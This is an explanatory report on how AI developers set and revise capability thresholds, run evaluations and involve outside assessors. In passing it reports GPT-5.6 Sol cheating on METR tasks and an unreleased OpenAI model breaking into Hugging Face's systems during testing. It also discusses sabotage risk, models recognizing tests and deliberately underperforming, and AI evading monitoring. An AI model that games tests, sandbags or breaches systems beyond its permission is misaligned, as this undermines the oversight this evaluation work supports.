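The tests for AI research ability ran out earlier. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had used automated tests to rule this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of them. Anthropic then based its judgement partly on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not do the job.

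The 16 employees knew both the job and the model, so their opinion was useful, but they were judging their own employer's product and outsiders couldn't check their answers. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar report, explaining the main risks from a model with goals of its own and how Anthropic had reduced them.

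METR was running out of hard tasks too. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated the time horizon of an early Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR reported that it could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

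METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it used poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also relied on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, which both suggested that Mythos 5 was a typical improvement over earlier models. The trend is useful evidence about typical new models, but it is a weak safeguard against the unusual ones that thresholds are most needed to catch.

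Later that month METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how METR scored the model's cheating. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes (eWeek, 2026). METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure. The lower figure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to complete those tasks without cheating. OpenAI had answered a questionnaire for this evaluation, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

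By autumn METR was relying much more on company information. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and METR read a private version along with extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Inside information made METR's assessment less reassuring on this point, which suggests that the access hadn't simply led METR to adopt the company's view. Anthropic could redact confidential details, but METR was free to disclose whether the redactions mattered to its findings.

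On November 2, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company also admitted it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document that describes the model's tests and risks), Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

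The next day, November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. The policy also allows this, since an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. But the deciding evidence was an internal forecast, which outsiders can't check by running a benchmark.

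Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) on November 30. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 doesn't make such a pause automatic when Anthropic meets the threshold. Anthropic commits to delay only in certain competitive situations, for example if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise it promises to "strongly consider" pausing.

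### Biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapons. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. The safeguards at this level include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and protection against theft of the model. A developer that applies these safeguards no longer needs a test to show that the model falls below the threshold. If the model is below it, the main drawback is that the filters hinder some legitimate users.

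Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because tests of today's model can predict the next model's capabilities only if progress is fairly smooth.

The higher threshold is also hard to test directly. It compares the model with one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists working on a complete project, and exam questions can cover only a small part of that work. For Mythos Preview in the spring, Anthropic had combined automated tests with trials involving people and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. Together these give a fuller picture than a score, but someone still has to decide how much each piece of evidence should count.

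### Have the developers moved the goalposts?

Sceptics who raise the bar for intelligence after a machine passes a test deny the machine some credit. A developer that raises the bar for danger can put off expensive safeguards, so it has more to gain from the change. Sometimes, though, a threshold is a poor proxy and deserves correction. These are the main revisions:

| Developer and date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
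|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own needs stricter safeguards | Such a model needs further testing |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Specified tests decide whether a model is near a threshold | Anthropic makes a case that the model is far enough away |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release above "medium" risk | Release at "high" risk with adequate safeguards |
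| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Separate company plans from recommendations for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical levels only | Earlier, tracked levels in some areas |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unclear whether AI that only offsets a slowdown counts | It doesn't count |

Anthropic said it made the first change because self-copying, at the level it had originally considered, didn't call for stricter safeguards. If that is right, the change corrected a poor proxy for danger. Anthropic gave up specified tests because they might miss new risks or be too strict, and because its most accurate tests changed too often to be approved in advance.

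The experience with Opus 4.6 supports this reasoning, since a policy tied to the old tests would have relied on tests the model had exhausted. But outsiders can check a score against a fixed pass mark more easily than a developer's overall argument. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. It considered the promise needlessly complex because dangerous abilities don't emerge in distinct groups. Keeping it might have led the company to prepare harder tests before Opus 4.6 exhausted the existing ones.

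OpenAI presented its 2025 revision as setting clear criteria for which abilities to prioritize. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company dropped its "low" and "medium" levels to concentrate on the two highest. Fortune (2025) added that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. How much the new rule relaxed the old one depends on whether OpenAI measures risk before or after adding safeguards, because safeguards may lower a model's risk from high to medium. The exception for rivals' releases is harder to defend as a correction, since a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's model less capable.

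In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the revised framework applied only to specific dangers that OpenAI could name and measure. A developer that follows such a rule may overlook a danger that nobody has built a test for. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and notes that it required a model to automate attacks, although AI might greatly help human hackers well before that. It also calls the Critical threshold extremely high, but Astra reached it less than 17 months after the revision.

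Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now recommends measures for the whole industry but states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

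The timing supports the charge that the goalposts moved. On February 10 Anthropic wrote that it was struggling to rule out the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. The new policy took effect two weeks later, and the current version has no research threshold at that level. The lowest research threshold is now a model that could replace the company's entire research staff or help double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

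The policy now keeps some of the old protection under a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that might be able to carry out serious sabotage. A model with only a moderate ability to act on its own can reach this threshold. At first a developer may argue mainly that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. As that becomes harder to show, Anthropic expects the argument to depend more on monitoring, restricted access and evidence of how the model tends to behave.

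The July revision clarified that a doubling means progress at twice its previous pace. If a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of AI progress, and new AI tools for researchers doubled it again, progress would continue at its old speed and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in this case the existing trend might just continue. The definition fits that purpose, but some of the safeguards linked to the threshold protect against theft and misuse, and a stolen model is just as capable whether or not the industry is speeding up.

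In November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared the threshold met under the new wording. This counts against the idea that it revised the threshold only to avoid crossing it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because such a statement also advertises the company's progress to investors, and Anthropic had warned them that it might rewrite the policy again. The wider criticism has continued. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, describe a public statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, led by the Center for AI Safety and signed by more than 1,000 people.

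OpenAI applied its existing Critical threshold to Astra and added safeguards, even though it announced its latest safety policy rewrite just as Astra approached that threshold. Such timing would normally be a reason for suspicion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training on models meant for release, and a new monitoring system that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company's largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold.

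The rewrite also followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

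In September 2025, Google DeepMind narrowed its critical levels to the most serious threats, which on its own could have left lesser dangers without a threshold. The tracked levels it added in April 2026 partly fill that gap. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the same update raised the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups.

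### What the law requires developers to publish

Governments have begun to require documents like these. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

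A European Union code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. METR (2025) published a template for a framework based mainly on this code, with sections on how a developer identifies risks, sorts them into tiers and reduces them.

The voluntary policies helped to shape these laws, but developers don't necessarily use them to comply. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU. It covers models above the computing thresholds in those laws, whereas the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. Readers therefore have to compare the two sets of documents to distinguish a company's legal duties from its voluntary promises.

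## How should a safety threshold be tied to tests that can saturate or be gamed?

When Claude Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's tests for automated research, the company had to find other evidence at short notice. Developers can prepare for this by deciding in advance what each test result will mean and what they will do when a test stops being informative.

### Outcomes instead of scores

A developer can define the threshold as something that could happen in the world. Any test score is then evidence about that outcome, and the developer can replace the test later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes safety frameworks that do this. They specify an ability, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and use weapons of mass destruction, and leave the choice of tests open.

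Suppose a policy required safeguards once a model scored 80% on a virology exam. If the exam leaked, that score would no longer reliably indicate danger, and fixing the exam would also change the policy. If the policy instead defined the threshold as an outcome, the developer could switch to a harder exam without changing what counts as dangerous.

Outcomes are harder to observe than scores, and a developer could keep insisting that the evidence falls short. To limit this, the policy can list the tests that bear on each outcome and explain why they do. The Forum's example is a simulated attack in which novices try to carry out a core sequence of steps with and without a model. The difference in their success rates is evidence about the outcome, and outsiders can argue about how closely the simulation resembles the real threat.

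Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same difference in temperature. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that a model is 80% of the way to being dangerous. A trigger can still work without equal steps, because it only has to separate models that may have the ability from those that almost certainly don't. The lack of equal steps is a bigger problem for forecasts of how soon a model will get from one level to the next.

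### Deciding what a result means

A developer that interprets a result only after seeing it can usually find a reason to explain it away. The policy can prevent this by fixing three things before testing starts:

- the result that requires stronger safeguards
- the result that would show the model lacks the ability
- the signs that the test has saturated, such as several models solving over 80% of the tasks

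If the test saturates before a model reaches the trigger, the developer treats the threshold as reached unless other evidence rules it out.

Showing that a model lacks an ability takes many failed attempts. Suppose a model makes 30 independent attempts at a dangerous task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 9.5%, so the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 9.5%. A success rate that high is still dangerous if an attacker can try many times. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

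The attempts also have to be independent. In the METR data described earlier, a model's repeated runs on one task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the 30 attempts were ten runs on each of three tasks, and the repeats added no information, they would count as only three failures and the upper limit would be 63%. A policy should therefore set a minimum number of different tasks as well as a number of attempts.

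Treating a saturated test as a crossed threshold will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, as it probably would have with Opus 4.6. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. But METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a risky field of research.

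The false alarm would have had little effect in that case, because Anthropic published a risk report anyway. It would matter more where a threshold requires expensive security. The rule also gives a developer a reason to prepare harder tests before the old ones saturate.

### Growth between tests

A model can pass from safe to dangerous between two rounds of testing. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and the developer tests every six, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between tests. A model just below the trigger in one round could have about three times that horizon by the next, so the developer has to set the trigger no higher than about a third of the dangerous level.

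Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks:

| Schedule | Growth before safeguards are ready | Highest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Test every month | 1.2-fold | 132 hours |
| Test every six months | 3.2-fold | 50 hours |
| Test every six months, then take three months to add safeguards | 5.7-fold | 28 hours |

The trigger needs a further margin for measurement error. The choice of tasks alone can double or halve METR's estimates, so the cautious trigger in the last row would be 14 hours. If the estimates were accurate and growth stayed on trend, models would reach that trigger about a year before they became dangerous. If a monthly test is inexpensive, testing every month is a less burdensome way to stay safe than accepting such an early trigger. A developer could run a short test often and a thorough one when the short test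 shows a model getting close to the trigger.

All these figures assume steady growth. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures had accelerated, and METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculated that one basic measure of OpenAI's models has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 2.4, a model just under a 50-hour trigger could reach about 285 hours by the next test, well past the dangerous level. Developers need to recalculate the trigger whenever the trend changes, and even then a single model could jump from below the trigger to past the dangerous level between tests.

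### Expiry dates

A developer can also estimate how long a test will take to saturate. If the hardest tasks in a collection take people 40 hours and the best model has a time horizon of 10 hours, that horizon has to double twice to reach the limit, which will take about seven months at the current pace. If the test were set to expire after six months, the developer would have to look for a replacement before the model reached the limit.

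Lists of tests in laws and regulations need such dates even more. Akhtar and colleagues warn that regulators often can't update a fixed list as fast as its benchmarks become outdated. They want a live index that monitors saturation. In early 2026, one METR researcher expected that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in frontier models.

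Any expiry date for a test is somewhat arbitrary, and a strict one would retire sound tests and interrupt the record of progress. Most of these problems would be avoided if the organization that runs the test could extend the date by showing that the best models still score well below the ceiling and that the items haven't leaked. When a test must be replaced, an older model's scores on both versions can link the two sets of results.

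### Private tests and minimum effort

If an outside organization holds the test, a developer can't easily train towards the trigger, even by accident. But Angulo and colleagues point out that keeping the items private blocks only one of the five routes they identify to a misleading score. They propose that every reported score come with a short form covering the types of item tested, the elicitation budget, the controls against contamination and whether the evaluator also tried regenerated items. The evaluator may enter "unknown", so readers can at least see what nobody checked.

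Secrecy also hides mistakes, as it did with FrontierMath. Like Truong and colleagues, Esposito and Zhang recommend public procedures and an independent custodian. They add that a private organization will spend too little on good tests because it receives only part of the benefit. If a better test costs $3 million and is worth $10 million to society, but its maker can recover only $2 million, nobody will build it without public money. The argument is broadly sound, though their evidence that expert labour is scarce comes from micro1, a company with a commercial interest in it.

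A private test is of little use if nobody tries hard to get the model to pass. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance and keep the test version constant. A minimum standard could also require good tools, a model without its safety filters, and at least as many attempts as a determined attacker would make.

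Users may find better prompts and tools after a model's release, so even tests that meet a high standard can underestimate what the model will eventually do. The developer therefore also needs a margin below the dangerous level and new tests when better tools appear. Models can also recognize tests and may score below their ability, so effort alone may not be enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" had raised METR's confidence, but METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

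### Evidence with different weaknesses

A second test helps most when it misses dangerous models for different reasons than the first. If two tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 1% of the time. But if weak elicitation causes both errors, the tests could miss it together 10% of the time, in which case the second test adds nothing.

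*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. They include randomized experiments, staff surveys, the share of research spending that goes on capital, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers. None is reliable alone, but some are more informative together. For instance, greater use of AI for high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in its work were also rising. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports on three similar matters: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

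More measures also produce more false alarms. If any of five independent measures can trigger safeguards, and each gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The policy has to specify in advance how to combine the measures, or a developer can choose the reassuring ones afterwards.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the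 results didn't know who had used AI, and the models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

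The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people finished. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

The design also left out work that a real attacker would have to do, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

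Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the models alone often did better still. The study was small (10 people did most of the written tasks and 47 did the programming), but the contrast suggests that a threshold based only on biology exams could trigger long before novices could do the work in a laboratory.

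Such trials take too long to inform a decision about whether to release a particular model. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. Developers can use them to check what a benchmark score means in practice and repeat them when models or their users have changed substantially.

### What a staff survey can show

Asking employees what a model can do is much faster. METR's review describes the survey of 16 people that Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, which was a poor way to rule out a danger. Respondents estimated the chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in tools, and the lowest answer they could choose was "under 50%". Even if all 16 had chosen it, they might still have thought the chance was 40%.

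Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and most changed or explained their answers. METR thought the follow-up could have pushed them towards lower estimates, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no.

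METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option such as "under 1%". It also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, a problem that better wording won't solve. Still, if several people who use a model every day say in a survey that it could replace a colleague, the developer should investigate, whatever the benchmarks show.

### Assessors with inside access

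Outside evaluators can avoid some of these conflicts of interest if they can see the same information as employees. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

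METR soon assessed something no benchmark could measure, the pace of AI development at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions. It warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even METR, with full access, had not settled the matter.

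A month before the announcement, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that such an arrangement couldn't work because METR has too few staff, its employees have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Anthropic's rule that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company doesn't address friendships or the power to end the arrangement. But METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, and its terms have improved, since Anthropic could veto a whole review in the spring but could only redact in October. The objection about authority remains, because METR can report that a threshold has been crossed but can't make Anthropic act on it.

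### Why Anthropic opposes a limit based on one number

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on test questions. It measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to reason and act as an assistant. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought loss was a good candidate for one measure among several.

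In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 and published the company's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The Japanese news site oaoage (2026) summarizes them: loss misses what models gain from later training, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or measure, and a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

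The first drawback is easy to see in OpenAI's models. The third column is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher on the index. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that developers held at such a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

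Kaplan favours combining measures of general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The combined measures are a better basis for a threshold than loss alone, but the capability index depends on benchmarks that can saturate. Loss is useful alongside them because it fails for different reasons. Developers would first have to agree on a common text for measuring loss, because each now measures it on its own code, and only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

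### Telling a revision from an evasion

Better tests and better evidence will sometimes show that a threshold is in the wrong place. Replacing a worn-out test needs little ceremony if the outcome it measures stays the same. Changing the outcome needs a written procedure, which the developer adopts before it has a model close to the line:

1. Publish the old and new wording, with the evidence for the change.
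2. Apply both versions to every current model and report where they disagree.
3. Let stricter rules take effect at once, but make looser ones wait, for example six months.
4. Ask an outside assessor to publish an opinion.

The second step shows whether any model benefits from the change. The developer gains nothing immediate if both versions give the same verdict on every current model, but it has more to explain if the new wording exempts the model it is about to release. Under the third step, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite could not have removed the threshold for entry-level research until late August, and models tested in the meantime would have been held to it.

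A waiting period can also prolong a genuine mistake, such as a threshold that requires safeguards against a harmless ability. Letting an assessor approve exceptions would deal with the clearest cases. A voluntary procedure can't prevent evasion, because the company can rewrite it. But it makes evasion easier to recognize, since the company would have to break a public rule or change it at a suspicious time.

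### False alarms, delay and expense

Most of these rules trigger safeguards earlier or make testing more expensive. Participants in the biology trial alone spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. False alarms also keep useful models from people who would do no harm with them.

Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent harm worth L if the model is dangerous. They are worth adding when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds C/L. If the harm is 50 times the cost, that chance must exceed 2%.

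In the earlier example, a model had a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. Failing a well-run test lowered that chance to 0.7%, so the developer could do without the safeguards. Failing a test with weak elicitation left it at 6.5%, and a saturated test left it at 10%, so in both cases the developer should add them. Careful testing can therefore save money. But if the harm were only five times the cost of the safeguards, they would be justified only above a 20% chance, which none of the three results reaches.

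Nobody knows the size of these losses precisely. The developer pays for most of the safeguards and the delay, while other people would suffer most of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will set the limit too high, which is a reason to give outsiders a say in setting it. A graded response can make a false alarm less disruptive. The first warning could lead to closer monitoring and restricted access, which the developer can quickly reverse. A pause could wait for a second kind of evidence unless the first is already strong.
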